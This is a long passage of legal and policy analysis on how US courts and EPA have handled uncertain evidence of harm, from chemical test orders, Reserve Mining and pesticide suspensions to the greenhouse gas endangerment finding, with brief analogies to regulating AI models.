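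The test has two parts, so it is unclear how low an overall probability of harm would satisfy it. EPA needs a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting that people are exposed, and another for suspecting that the chemical is toxic enough at that level of exposure. If officials gave each suspicion a one-in-five chance of being right, and the two were independent, the chance that both were right would be one in 25. Wald did not say whether that would be enough. In practice, EPA used what she called a "see-saw". Once both suspicions passed the minimum, it accepted weaker evidence of exposure when the evidence of toxicity was stronger.

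The ruling also held that to defeat an inference of exposure, a company's evidence has to reduce the chance of exposure to something theoretical. If the evidence only casts doubt on exposure, EPA does not have to produce a witness or a measurement. Proof that a plant keeps the chemical in sealed equipment might be enough. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit had called a case about enclosed, controlled production a "close one" and returned it to EPA. Site inspections and tests of all five kinds of glove would have helped the industry more than a questionnaire. The rarity of spills did not help its case either, since a single dose of some chemicals can harm a fetus.

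Wald decided only that EPA's reading of "may present" was permissible, under a doctrine of deference that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Her test would probably survive, because the arguments from the committee report and section 6 do not depend on deference. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit interpreted similar words, "may present substantial danger", in the law on cleaning up polluted sites. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026), the court gave EPA's reading no deference but still held that a possibility of danger is enough if it is real and not merely hypothesised.

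### Few tests, then orders instead of rules

The companies had to test the acid while the case went on, because the court had refused to suspend the rule. The last results reached EPA in June 1988, four months before the decision and four years after the committee's recommendation. Congress's auditors found that by 2005 EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews.

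The low threshold did not help much because EPA had to write a rule for every chemical or group of chemicals it wanted tested, with a proposal, public comments and a record that could withstand a lawsuit. The Environmental Defense Fund (2023), an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that EPA therefore rarely had adequate or timely information. Congress came to a similar view, and in 2016 it let EPA order tests without writing a rule whenever new information "is necessary" to evaluate a chemical's risk.

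EPA can issue these orders when it lacks data it needs about a chemical. It does not have to make a separate finding that the chemical may be dangerous, though it will usually have made one already when it gave the chemical high priority for evaluation. But it must publish a Statement of Need explaining why it needs the data, what it learned from existing information, why it chose an order, and why any tests on vertebrates are unavoidable. It must also consider the cost of the tests and whether laboratories can do them.

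The first major ruling on the new power went against EPA, but it sided with the agency on the evidence needed. In 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test whether 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, harms the reproduction of earthworms and birds. The industry challenged the bird test, which involves feeding the chemical to quail. Judge Henderson (2024) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that EPA did not have to show that birds were exposed at any particular level, and that Wald's test did not apply to these orders. Henderson also accepted speed as a sufficient reason for choosing an order. One of the three judges did not join the opinion on either the evidence needed or speed.

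The court vacated the order anyway, because EPA had kept its reasons in unpublished files. EPA stated in the order that no alternative to animal testing would work. Its lawyers later explained that, for example, one computer model predicted harm only to aquatic species and another dealt with cancer in humans. An EPA official also told the court that toxicologists do not extrapolate from mammals to birds. Any of these reasons might have counted if EPA had published them with the order. The files also contained an estimate that the bird test would cost $288,283, but the companies saw it only after they had sued.

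*Biestek* suggests that an AI regulator could sometimes rely on an expert who keeps her data confidential, but *Vinyl Institute* suggests that an agency ordering tests should publish enough of its reasons for the company to respond to them.

EPA's next attempt came in October 2024, when it ordered five companies to supply data on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, one of the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS. Inside EPA's *EPA Test Order May Mark Path Under Novel D.C. Circuit TSCA Precedent* (2024) described the order as an early sign of how the agency would try to meet the new standard. An industry group sued that December (Borst, *EPA faces suit over 'forever chemicals' test order*, 2024). By mid-July 2026, a court had paused the first known test-order case since *Vinyl Institute*, apparently this one. EPA had issued no further test orders by mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA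 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

People who want more testing have less recourse to the courts than companies that want less. When one group petitioned EPA to require tests of 54 PFAS, EPA granted the petition but chose its own testing plan. The Fourth Circuit held that the Act lets courts review only the denial of a petition, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Fourth Circuit Affirms That Federal Courts Lack Jurisdiction to Review EPA Grant*.

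### When a test is worth ordering

The case for a low threshold is that a test usually costs far less than a ban, and a mistaken test order does far less damage than a mistaken ban. Suppose restricting 1,1,2-trichloroethane would have a net benefit of $10 million if the quail test revealed serious harm. Under the break-even rule, the test is worth ordering at EPA's price if the chance of that result is above about 2.9%. The same reasoning supports calls for AI laws that gather evidence before they restrict anything.

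But a test has this value only if the regulator can act on the result. If there were an even chance that a court would strike down the restriction, the break-even probability would double to about 5.8%. After the methylene chloride ruling, EPA has to take that possibility seriously.

The true cost can also be higher than the estimate. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) reports complaints from a business that manages testing for companies that EPA underestimates the burden. The business also says that orders issued in 2021 for nine chemicals required hand-wipe tests with a protocol that nobody had validated for the purpose, using equipment that was either incompatible with the chemicals or not on sale. Bergeson & Campbell has an interest here, since its lawyers filed the suit over the PFAS order. But the complaint about the protocol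 is specific enough to take seriously, and any regulator that orders tests in a young field could make the same mistake.

The "may present" standard works less well when it triggers more than a test. The Act also applies it to new chemicals, where the finding leads to an order that can restrict the product before it reaches the market. Beveridge & Diamond report that in the first half of 2026, EPA found only 13 new submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. Every other review it completed ended in a "may present" finding, and 571 submissions were waiting on 1 June. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told the Senate on behalf of an industry coalition that the difference between the two phrases was unclear and had caused significant problems. Almost any untested substance "may" be harmful, so the standard does little to separate riskier products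 from safer ones.

Testing can also become a way to postpone a decision. The Act gave EPA until June 2023 to evaluate 1,1,2-trichloroethane, and the evaluation was still unfinished in mid-2026. In December 2024 EPA gave five more chemicals high priority, which set a three-year deadline for evaluating them. Beveridge & Diamond expect no test orders for these chemicals until companies have submitted their existing studies, and EPA has extended the deadline for submitting them to May 2027. This would leave seven months for new tests, or thirteen if EPA used the one extension the Act allows. The makers of 2-ethylhexanoic acid had eighteen months for theirs. Companies can keep selling the chemicals in the meantime, because a test order does not take an existing chemical off the market.

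## Stopping a hazard at once: Reserve Mining and the pesticide suspensions

When officials stop a product at once instead of ordering tests, the company loses sales before it gets a full hearing. Federal judges in the 1970s still accepted quite uncertain evidence for halting two pesticides, but other judges refused to close an iron-ore plant that was putting asbestos-like fibres into a city's drinking water. Both disputes concerned cancers that might take decades to appear, and both depended heavily on the meaning of "imminent".

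### The fibres in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. Minnesota had issued a permit in 1947 on the company's theory that the waste would settle in a deep trough offshore. The federal government sued in February 1972, and three states and several environmental groups joined the suit. They argued at first about ordinary water pollution, but in June 1973 they began to argue that the ore contained fibres almost identical to amosite, a form of asbestos, and that people were breathing them in Silver Bay and drinking them in Duluth.

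Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days. On 20 April 1974 he ordered Reserve's plant, which employed about 3,000 people, to stop its discharges immediately. He found that the discharges "substantially" endangered health, and that Reserve had refused to propose a workable plan for disposing of the waste on land. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) records that he answered the objection about lost jobs by saying Reserve could put its employees to work on the construction.

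The federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, suspended his order two days later. A party seeking such a stay normally has to show that it will probably win its appeal and that waiting will do less harm than acting. In *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974), three judges treated the danger to health as the deciding question on both points, and concluded that Lord's finding would probably not survive the appeal. Nobody knew how many fibres people were taking in, or how many were safe. Arnold Brown of the Mayo Clinic, the main court-appointed expert, testified that any count of the fibres could be nine times too high or nine times too low. The judges extended the stay on condition that Reserve promptly produce a plan to end the pollution. The Supreme Court twice declined to lift the stay. The second time, in *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co* (1974), four justices added that the plaintiffs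 could ask again if the appeal was still undecided at the end of January 1975.

### What the evidence could support

The case against the fibres began with asbestos workers. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' principal medical witness, had found five to eight times the expected number of lung-cancer deaths among them, and two to three times the expected number from gastrointestinal cancer. A London study of mesothelioma, a rare and lethal cancer, suggested danger at lower exposures too. Of the 45 victims in the study who had never worked with asbestos, nine had lived with an asbestos worker and eleven had lived within half a mile of an asbestos plant.

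That evidence was hard to apply to Silver Bay. The air there contained about 0.06 fibres per cubic centimetre, significantly more than the air of St Paul but only about an eightieth of the legal limit for workplaces. Most of the fibres were too short to count towards that limit, and scientists disagreed about whether short fibres cause cancer.

The evidence of harm in Duluth was weaker still, because people there were swallowing the fibres, and every study tying asbestos to human disease concerned breathing it. Asbestos workers may have developed gastrointestinal cancer because they coughed up fibres and swallowed them, but Selikoff acknowledged other explanations. Another of the plaintiffs' witnesses, William Nicholson, calculated that someone who drank Duluth's water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres as an asbestos worker did in four years. He assumed 25 million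 fibres per litre, twice the average the trial court found. With the court's figure, the proportion falls to about one-third. A company witness, using other assumptions, thought someone would have to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

Lord's experts therefore looked for the fibres in tissue from recently deceased residents who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years, and compared it with tissue from Houston, where the water contained no asbestos. The Duluth tissue was virtually free of fibres that could have come from Reserve. Before the results arrived, Selikoff had endorsed the design and testified that if the fibres did not turn up in appreciable quantities, he would venture that there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The objection was fair,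 since each specimen represented a microscopic area of the body, but it would have been more persuasive if they had raised it before seeing the results. Brown concluded that the study showed there was no emergency, though it did not rule out a danger.

Cancer statistics were less informative. A study covering 1969 to 1972 found no excess gastrointestinal cancer in Duluth. But cancers from asbestos take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had opened in 1955, so almost none would have appeared by then.

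Brown's answer depended on the purpose of the question. As a scientist, he could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay would get cancer, but as a physician he thought that a known human carcinogen should be removed from the air or water if possible.

### A reasonable concern, and time to comply

In the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), all five judges who heard the full appeal accepted both answers, finding that harm was not more likely than not but that the fibres raised "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That concern was enough for them to order Reserve to end the pollution. The federal water law applied to pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the judges read "endangering" to include potential harm, relying partly on a dissent from an early decision in *Ethyl*, which had gone against EPA before the 1976 ruling upheld its limits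 on lead in gasoline.

This was not enough to close the plant. Lord had called the danger substantial without estimating either its probability or its consequences, and the judges thought he needed both to choose a remedy. They considered harm from the water unlikely and found somewhat better support for harm from the air. Closing the plant, however, was certain to cause losses. It produced about 12% of the country's iron ore, according to Resources for the Future's *Compromise on Taconite*, and the steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage health more surely than the fibres would. Reserve had also changed its position since the trial and offered to spend $243 million on moving the waste to land and filtering the air.

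The judges therefore set different timetables for the two hazards. Reserve had to start reducing its air emissions immediately, aiming for the level in a city like St Paul. For the water, it had a reasonable time to build a disposal site on land, or a year to shut down if Minnesota would not offer an acceptable site. Either side could ask for a different timetable if new science changed the assessment of the danger.

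With a slow carcinogen, how much risk each extra year of exposure adds matters more than whether the danger is imminent, which is what the judges asked. By 1974 the plant had been discharging waste for 19 years. If the risk rises in proportion to total exposure, three more years would add about 16% to the risk of someone who had drunk the water from the start. That supports giving the company time, but the argument is weaker for a newborn, whose whole exposure still lay ahead. Workers who spent less than three months in an asbestos factory had also shown more cancer, so even brief exposures could matter.

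Better filtering could have protected both groups while the plant kept running. The Army Corps of Engineers was already supplying filtered water, but the government told the court that only one of six communities was going ahead with filtering its whole supply. The others relied on filtered taps in public eating places and a few fire halls. The judges told Lord to continue this service but did not require more, which is the least convincing part of their decision.

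The Eighth Circuit removed Lord from the case in January 1976 for bias and for deliberately disregarding its earlier ruling, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). That October it upheld a deadline of 7 July 1977 for ending the discharges into the lake, unless the parties settled their dispute over the site on land. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) adds that the court upheld fines against Reserve only because the waste had discoloured the water. The company's permit prohibited "material adverse effects", which a reasonable medical concern did not prove. That concern could justify ending the pollution but not, by itself, punishing the company for past discharges.

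### "Imminent hazard" in pesticide law

A company cannot sell a pesticide in the United States unless EPA has registered it, and the company bears the burden of showing its safety for as long as it stays on the market. EPA can permanently withdraw a registration, which the law calls cancellation, but a company that objects is entitled to a full hearing. According to EPA's statement in CropLife's *EPA Issues Emergency Order to Stop Use of Pesticide DCPA*, cancellation takes several months if the company does not object and potentially several years if it does.

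Congress therefore let EPA suspend a registration in the meantime if it finds an imminent hazard. Under the statute, an imminent hazard exists when continued use during the cancellation proceeding would probably cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Those effects include risks to people, and EPA must consider the pesticide's benefits when deciding whether they are unreasonable. The company can demand a faster hearing before the suspension begins. In an emergency, EPA can suspend the registration first and hold that hearing afterwards.

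In 1975 the D.C. Circuit decided how much evidence EPA needed to suspend two insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. It held that a suspension was a preliminary assessment of the probabilities. EPA needed "respectable scientific authority" on its side, but it could act even if other respectable scientists disagreed. The evidence in that case was fairly strong. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) called the case "open-and-shut" and Reserve Mining doubtful by comparison.

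A closer case followed within months. Farmers used heptachlor and chlordane against insects in the soil, applying about seven million pounds to cornfields in 1975. EPA began proceedings to cancel most uses in November 1974. In July 1975, citing new evidence of cancer, it announced that it would suspend the two pesticides without waiting for those proceedings to finish. Velsicol, the only manufacturer, demanded a hearing, which began on 12 August and closed on 4 December. The administrative law judge recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find it conclusive that the pesticides caused cancer in laboratory animals. On 24 December the head of EPA overruled him and suspended most uses. In EPA's view, the judge was wrong to require conclusive evidence when probable evidence was enough.

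The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) upheld almost all of this. EPA had five studies of mice and one of rats. Velsicol objected that mice develop tumours too easily and that few of the tumours had spread. Two of its witnesses considered spread essential to a diagnosis of cancer. But five of Velsicol's consultants agreed with five EPA witnesses that the animals' cells had changed in ways that indicated malignancy. None of the studies was negative, and studies of people had not established that the pesticides were safe.

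EPA also had to connect the mouse results to people, which it did by showing that people were exposed. Residues turned up regularly in meat, fish, poultry and dairy products, and more than 90% of Americans had breakdown products of the two pesticides in their body fat. No such evidence had turned up in the Duluth tissue study. EPA did not have to calculate how many people would get cancer. The ban on formaldehyde foam later failed because of that calculation.

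Velsicol argued that EPA should have to prove the hazard because a suspension is a drastic step. The judges held that EPA had to present an affirmative case, after which the company had to persuade the agency that the pesticide was safe or that its benefits outweighed its risks. Gaps in the evidence therefore counted against the product, whereas in Reserve Mining they counted in the plant's favour because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof. The burden of proof probably explains more of the difference in outcomes than the strength of the science does.

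The judges also ruled that an imminent hazard did not have to be a crisis. Serious harm only had to be substantially likely "during the year or two" that the full procedure would take. Tumours from a pesticide would rarely appear that quickly, so the ruling makes sense only if harm includes exposure that leads to disease later, even decades later. On that reading, which fits a definition concerned with the risk of continued use, "imminent" describes how soon people will be exposed.

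Under this definition, the evidence needed depends on how long the procedure takes. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each month of causing a serious accident. The chance is about 2% over a two-month hearing but 21% over two years, so a slow agency can more easily show that serious harm is likely before it finishes. But users also lose more from a two-year suspension than from a two-month one, and EPA has to count that loss.

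EPA made exceptions to the suspension. It let Velsicol keep producing the pesticides for use on corn until August 1976, and it let dealers sell stocks made before the end of July 1975. The Environmental Defense Fund wanted EPA to end both exceptions and collect the old stocks. The judges allowed the extra time for corn but told EPA to reconsider whether to collect the stocks.

### DCPA: an emergency after eleven years

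On 6 August 2024, EPA suspended DCPA, a weedkiller also sold as Dacthal, without a prior hearing. EPA (2024) described the order as its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. Growers had used DCPA on crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. EPA concluded that DCPA could harm the fetuses of pregnant women who worked with it or were near treated fields.

As EPA explained in the Federal Register (2024), it had earlier indications that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 it required AMVAC, the only company with registrations for DCPA, to supply several studies, including one comparing thyroid effects in pregnant rats and their young. AMVAC submitted a preliminary report in May 2021, which EPA found insufficient. In April 2022 EPA gave notice that it intended to suspend the product for lack of data. AMVAC submitted the full study that August, nine years after EPA had required it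 but within four months of the notice. EPA could threaten AMVAC's sales because the company had not supplied the data, without having to show that DCPA was dangerous.

In the study, fetal rats had disturbed thyroid hormones when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects even at 10 milligrams. EPA estimated that people handling DCPA could take in up to 2.42 milligrams. Maximum protective equipment did not remove the risk to them. EPA was also concerned about people more than 300 feet from a sprayed field and about workers who entered fields weeks after spraying, although the label let them return after 12 hours.

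This evidence was stronger than what EPA or the Consumer Product Safety Commission had in several of the earlier disputes. The highest estimate of human exposure was more than twice the dose that affected fetal rats, so EPA, unlike the Commission in the formaldehyde case, did not have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. It still had to extrapolate from rats to people and from hormone changes to later harm. For the second step, it relied on medical research linking thyroid disturbance before birth to lower IQ, impaired movement and low birth weight. EPA also noted that anyone would be unlikely to trace these problems in a child to a pesticide. Waiting for confirmed cases would therefore have been a poor way to find out whether the pesticide was harming children.

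EPA made the two findings required for an emergency order: that DCPA would be an imminent hazard while the cancellation case went on, and that serious harm was substantially likely during the shorter period needed for a suspension hearing. It weighed the risks against the benefits to growers, which it rated as high for kale, bok choy, leeks and green onions because there were few substitutes for DCPA. AMVAC had promised to halt sales until EPA approved new labels, but EPA replied that it could not enforce the promise and that growers still had supplies. Its order immediately banned all use, including of existing stocks, though people could return them to AMVAC. AMVAC could request a hearing only after the suspension had begun.

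The law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) says that EPA faces a heightened burden when it skips the prior hearing. EPA's timetable weakens its case for doing so. It had the rat study in August 2022 and the estimates of human exposure by May 2023. EPA warned the public in April 2024, four months before the order, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *EPA Stops Use of Dacthal*. It spent part of that time considering AMVAC's proposals for safer use, which was reasonable. But in 1975, a suspension with a hearing took less than five months from EPA's announcement to its decision. If EPA had announced an ordinary suspension in May 2023 and moved at the same speed, it could have given AMVAC a hearing first and still stopped DCPA by that autumn.

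### Waste sites and a present threat

The emergency provision of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on waste disposal, lets EPA sue when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003* (Trilling, 1981) divides this test into two elements. The waste must be something that may endanger people or the environment, and the danger must be both imminent and substantial. The paper cites Reserve Mining, among other cases, to argue that the government can meet the test with scientifically supported evidence of potential harm. Trilling had been a trial attorney in the Justice Department's hazardous waste section, so he was defending a reading that his former colleagues needed. The department had filed 59 suits under the provision by August 1981.

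Courts have read "imminent" here to require a threat that exists now, even if the harm comes much later. A stricter reading would be impractical for old waste sites. The landfill at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, had taken no waste since 1953, but it became a national scandal in 1978. If "imminent" meant that people were about to fall ill, EPA could not have used the power during most of those 25 years, when containing the waste would have done the most good. Requiring a present threat still excludes some cases, such as a site already cleaned up.

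The Eighth Circuit had used "imminent" more narrowly when it called the danger from Reserve's fibres "potential, not imminent or certain", but it was not interpreting this trigger. Congress had added similar emergency wording to the water law in October 1972, after the suit against Reserve began, and the judges mentioned that wording only to show that "endangering" required less. They considered imminence when choosing the remedy. Under the later reading, fibres entering the water every day might well have counted as a present threat, and a judge could still have given the company time to build its disposal site.

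In waste cases, too, a judge who finds imminent danger does not have to order a shutdown. The government has asked for fences, removal of leaking drums, studies of how far the contamination has spread, and monitoring. In *United States v. Price*, a 1981 case that Trilling cites, the judge refused a preliminary injunction but let the government's claims continue. The same Act lets EPA order monitoring and testing where waste "may present a substantial hazard", and EPA does not have to show that the hazard is imminent.

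### Hearings and deadlines compared

The procedures differed more than the science did:

| Case | Hearing before the restriction | Time before the activity had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Mining | Nine-month trial, then an appeal with the order on hold | Immediate steps on air; until July 1977 for the lake, subject to a settlement over the site |
| Heptachlor and chlordane | Expedited hearing of just under four months | Most production stopped on suspension; production for corn continued until August 1976 |
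| DCPA | None; the company could request one afterwards | None, including for existing stocks |
| Hazardous waste suits | Court proceedings, with orders possible before a full trial | Set by the judge for each site |

The DCPA order was the harshest, but it affected only three registered products from one company, and most growers of the larger crops had alternatives. Closing the Silver Bay plant would have removed the main employer from a town the company had built. Judges and officials in effect asked for better evidence when wrongly stopping an activity would do more harm, as the break-even rule recommends, although none of them did the calculation.

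The reasoning in the pesticide cases also depends on a suspension being temporary. Velsicol could still hope to win the cancellation case and return to the market with the same product. If a product becomes obsolete within months, suspending it through a two-year hearing is in practice a permanent ban. Emergency orders against AI models would therefore need either a much faster hearing or stronger evidence at the start.

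## Greenhouse gases: a finding made, upheld and rescinded

In 1999, nineteen environmental and renewable-energy organisations petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks. EPA refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. In 2009 EPA made an endangerment finding, a formal determination that the gases threaten public health and welfare, and a court upheld the finding in 2012. No court had held that the evidence was too weak when EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026. EPA did so mainly because its new leaders had concluded that the Clean Air Act never gave the agency power over climate change.

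### A duty to decide

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act covers any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the "judgment" of EPA's head, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted this wording in 1977, after the litigation over leaded gasoline, and it sets a low evidentiary threshold. Once EPA makes the finding, it "shall" regulate, so an administration that does not want to regulate has a reason never to make it.

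In 2003 EPA argued that the Clean Air Act did not let it address climate change. It added that regulating would be unwise even if the Act allowed it, because nobody had unequivocally established that greenhouse gases were causing global warming. It also cited voluntary programmes, the President's negotiations with developing countries and the inefficiency of tackling the problem piecemeal.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all of this by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had written the plurality opinion in the benzene case, noted that the Act defines an air pollutant to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, which plainly covers carbon dioxide. The word "judgment", he wrote, was "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". EPA could find that the gases endangered people, find that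 they did not, or give a reasonable explanation for not deciding. Its policy objections were not such an explanation, because they had nothing to do with whether the gases were dangerous. Scientific uncertainty could justify not deciding only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment".

That test is hard for an agency to meet. Officials who put the chance of serious harm at 30% do not know whether it will happen, but they have formed a judgment, and they must decide whether a 30% chance amounts to endangerment. They could claim profound uncertainty only if they had no reasonable basis for choosing 30% over 1% or 90%. Under a statute with the same wording, an AI regulator could not reject a petition about frontier models just by saying that the science is young. It would have to explain why existing evaluations and incident reports supported no judgment either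 way.

In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia (2007) objected that the majority had left EPA only one acceptable reason for putting off a judgment, and that neither the text nor precedent supported this. He had a point, since Section 202(a)(1) sets no deadline for the judgment, and an agency with limited staff might sensibly deal with a more immediate danger first. Stevens answered that if the duty kept an administration from pursuing other priorities, Congress had designed it that way. He left EPA wide latitude over the timing and content of any resulting rules.

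Chief Justice John Roberts, also in dissent, would have dismissed the case because he thought it a matter for Congress and the President. EPA had argued that American vehicles contributed too little to the problem for a court to intervene, especially as emissions from China and India were growing. Stevens replied that agencies do not usually solve huge problems "in one fell swoop", and that cutting emissions at home would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. But he was addressing Massachusetts's right to sue, not the meaning of section 202(a), so EPA could still make a similar argument nineteen years later.

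### How EPA built the finding

EPA's head, Lisa Jackson, signed the finding in December 2009. EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009) treated the mixture of six long-lived gases in the atmosphere, including carbon dioxide and methane, as a single form of air pollution. EPA then considered separately whether this mixture endangered people and whether new vehicles contributed to it.

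EPA relied mainly on scientific assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, and by two American research bodies. Together, these assessments covered thousands of studies. EPA concluded that human emissions were "very likely" the root cause of recent warming, which in the IPCC's usage at the time meant a probability above 90%. Three kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. First, the lowest layer of the atmosphere had warmed while the layer above it cooled, a pattern consistent with greenhouse gases, and natural forces alone would probably have cooled the planet over the same half-century. Second, historical estimates suggested that recent temperatures were unusually high. Third, computer models could reproduce the warming only when scientists included human emissions.

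Jackson then weighed the expected effects within the United States one at a time, giving some much more weight than others:

| Expected effect | How EPA weighed it |
|---|---|
| More ozone in the air people breathe | Strong and clear support for the finding |
| More heat waves | Support, although milder winters would prevent some deaths |
| Stronger hurricanes and floods | Clear support, even if the increase in risk was small |
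| Rising seas and strained water supplies | The clearest and strongest evidence of harm to welfare |
| Changes in crop yields | Possible gains roughly matching the risks at first, with growing risk of net losses later |
| More allergens and insect-borne disease | Some support, but too uncertain to carry much weight |

She did not combine these into a total, and she acknowledged that nobody could quantify all of them or measure them on one scale. Because the finding rested on her judgment of the risks taken together, refuting the evidence on allergens, for example, would not have changed it. For the same reason, it was hard to say what evidence would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

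Contribution was simpler to establish. The vehicles covered by section 202(a) produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and just over 23% of America's. They emitted more than any other country except China, Russia and India. EPA considered either percentage enough to show that the vehicles contributed to greenhouse gas pollution.

EPA received more than 380,000 comments, about 370,000 of them from mass mailings, and answered the significant points in eleven volumes. Some commenters wanted it to wait for Congress to pass a climate law or for international talks to finish, but EPA read the *Massachusetts* ruling as excluding such reasons. Others objected that EPA was making the finding before it had settled the vehicle standards, although it normally proposed the two together. They argued nobody could assess the finding without knowing what rules would follow. EPA replied that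 section 202(a) describes two separate decisions and does not specify their timing.

Separating the two decisions kept arguments about cost out of the scientific judgment. It also meant that EPA declared a danger without showing how much any measure would reduce it, and opponents of the finding criticized this omission for the next sixteen years.

### What the judges accepted in 2012

Texas, other states and many industry groups challenged the finding before the D.C. Circuit in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). The three judges issued an unsigned opinion rejecting every objection.

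One objection was that EPA had handed its judgment to the IPCC and the other assessment bodies. The judges called this "little more than a semantic trick". EPA had checked how these bodies worked and used their reports as evidence, and it was "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it dealt with a scientific question. The ruling gives some support to an agency that has few scientists of its own, but less to one that adopts an outside report without examining how it was produced.

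The industry groups disputed little of the evidence itself but argued that too much uncertainty remained. The judges answered by quoting the leaded-gasoline case: "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." Drawing on Stevens's opinion, they also reasoned that if some remaining uncertainty did not excuse EPA from deciding, it could not prevent EPA from finding a danger. They promised EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise.

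Texas complained that EPA had not identified the concentration of greenhouse gases, or the amount of climate change, at which danger begins. This resembled what the benzene plurality had required of OSHA, but Congress had worded EPA's statute differently. The judges explained that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a great harm can count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200 deaths both amount to 100 expected deaths. EPA did not have to set a minimum for either probability or severity. In the gasoline case, it had looked for a safe level of lead but gave up because people took in such different amounts of lead from food.

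Opponents also pointed to leaked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and to an IPCC report that had misstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers were retreating. EPA had not relied on either figure, and the IPCC had drawn on around 18,000 peer-reviewed studies. The ban on formaldehyde foam had been far more vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because its estimate of cancer risk came from one experiment on rats. A finding that an AI model has a dangerous capability would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on a single evaluation, however good.

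The industry groups then argued that EPA had to show its vehicle standards would meaningfully reduce the danger. The judges held that a significant contribution from vehicles was enough. They added that the standards would in any case prevent about 960 million metric tons of emissions over the lifetime of model year 2012 to 2016 vehicles.

The challengers came closest to succeeding with an argument about the consequences of regulation. Once EPA regulated greenhouse gases from cars, other parts of the Act required permits for large sources of the same gases, with thresholds so low that they would have covered hundreds of thousands of small businesses and buildings. The judges considered this irrelevant to whether the gases were dangerous. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc., et al. v. EPA*, the full court declined to rehear the case in December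 2012, over dissents from Judges Janice Rogers Brown and Brett Kavanaugh. The Supreme Court left the finding alone, but in June 2014 it limited what EPA could do with it, holding that greenhouse gases by themselves could not trigger these permits. The D.C. Circuit then struck down the parts of EPA's rules that would have reached roughly six million small sources.

### The withdrawal in 2026

When EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in August 2025, it challenged both the finding's legal basis and its science. For the scientific challenge, it used a draft report by the Climate Working Group, a small panel that the Department of Energy had convened. In a court filing quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the states, cities and environmental groups now suing EPA call the panel "a cherry-picked group of climate skeptics". They say it has since disbanded and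 that a federal judge found it had broken transparency laws. Menton, who supports the withdrawal, considers the panel's members some of the best people in the field.

*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that EPA dropped the scientific challenge from its final rule, released on 12 February 2026. EPA therefore withdrew the finding without determining that greenhouse gases are safe. It argued instead that section 202(a) covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not gases that act through the global climate. It added that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had wanted EPA to take on so large a question. The rule abolished every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, going back to model year 2012.

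EPA also cited "futility", arguing that limits on American vehicles would affect the climate too little to matter. Kranz and colleagues point out that this is a scientific conclusion, even though EPA presented the rule as a legal one. They accuse EPA of blurring scientific and legal analysis and of misapplying the Supreme Court's precedents.

In the break-even rule, the futility argument concerns e, the share of the harm that a measure averts. On the 2009 figures, eliminating vehicle emissions would cut the world's emissions by only 4%. But the rule compares a measure's cost with e × H, and H is very large here. Suppose climate change did $1 trillion of damage a year, and the damage fell in proportion to emissions. Cutting vehicle emissions by a quarter would avert 1% of the damage, or $10 billion a year, which would justify any standard that cost less. The benefit would be much smaller if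 EPA counted only damage inside the United States, so the choice of whose losses to count could matter more than the climate modelling.

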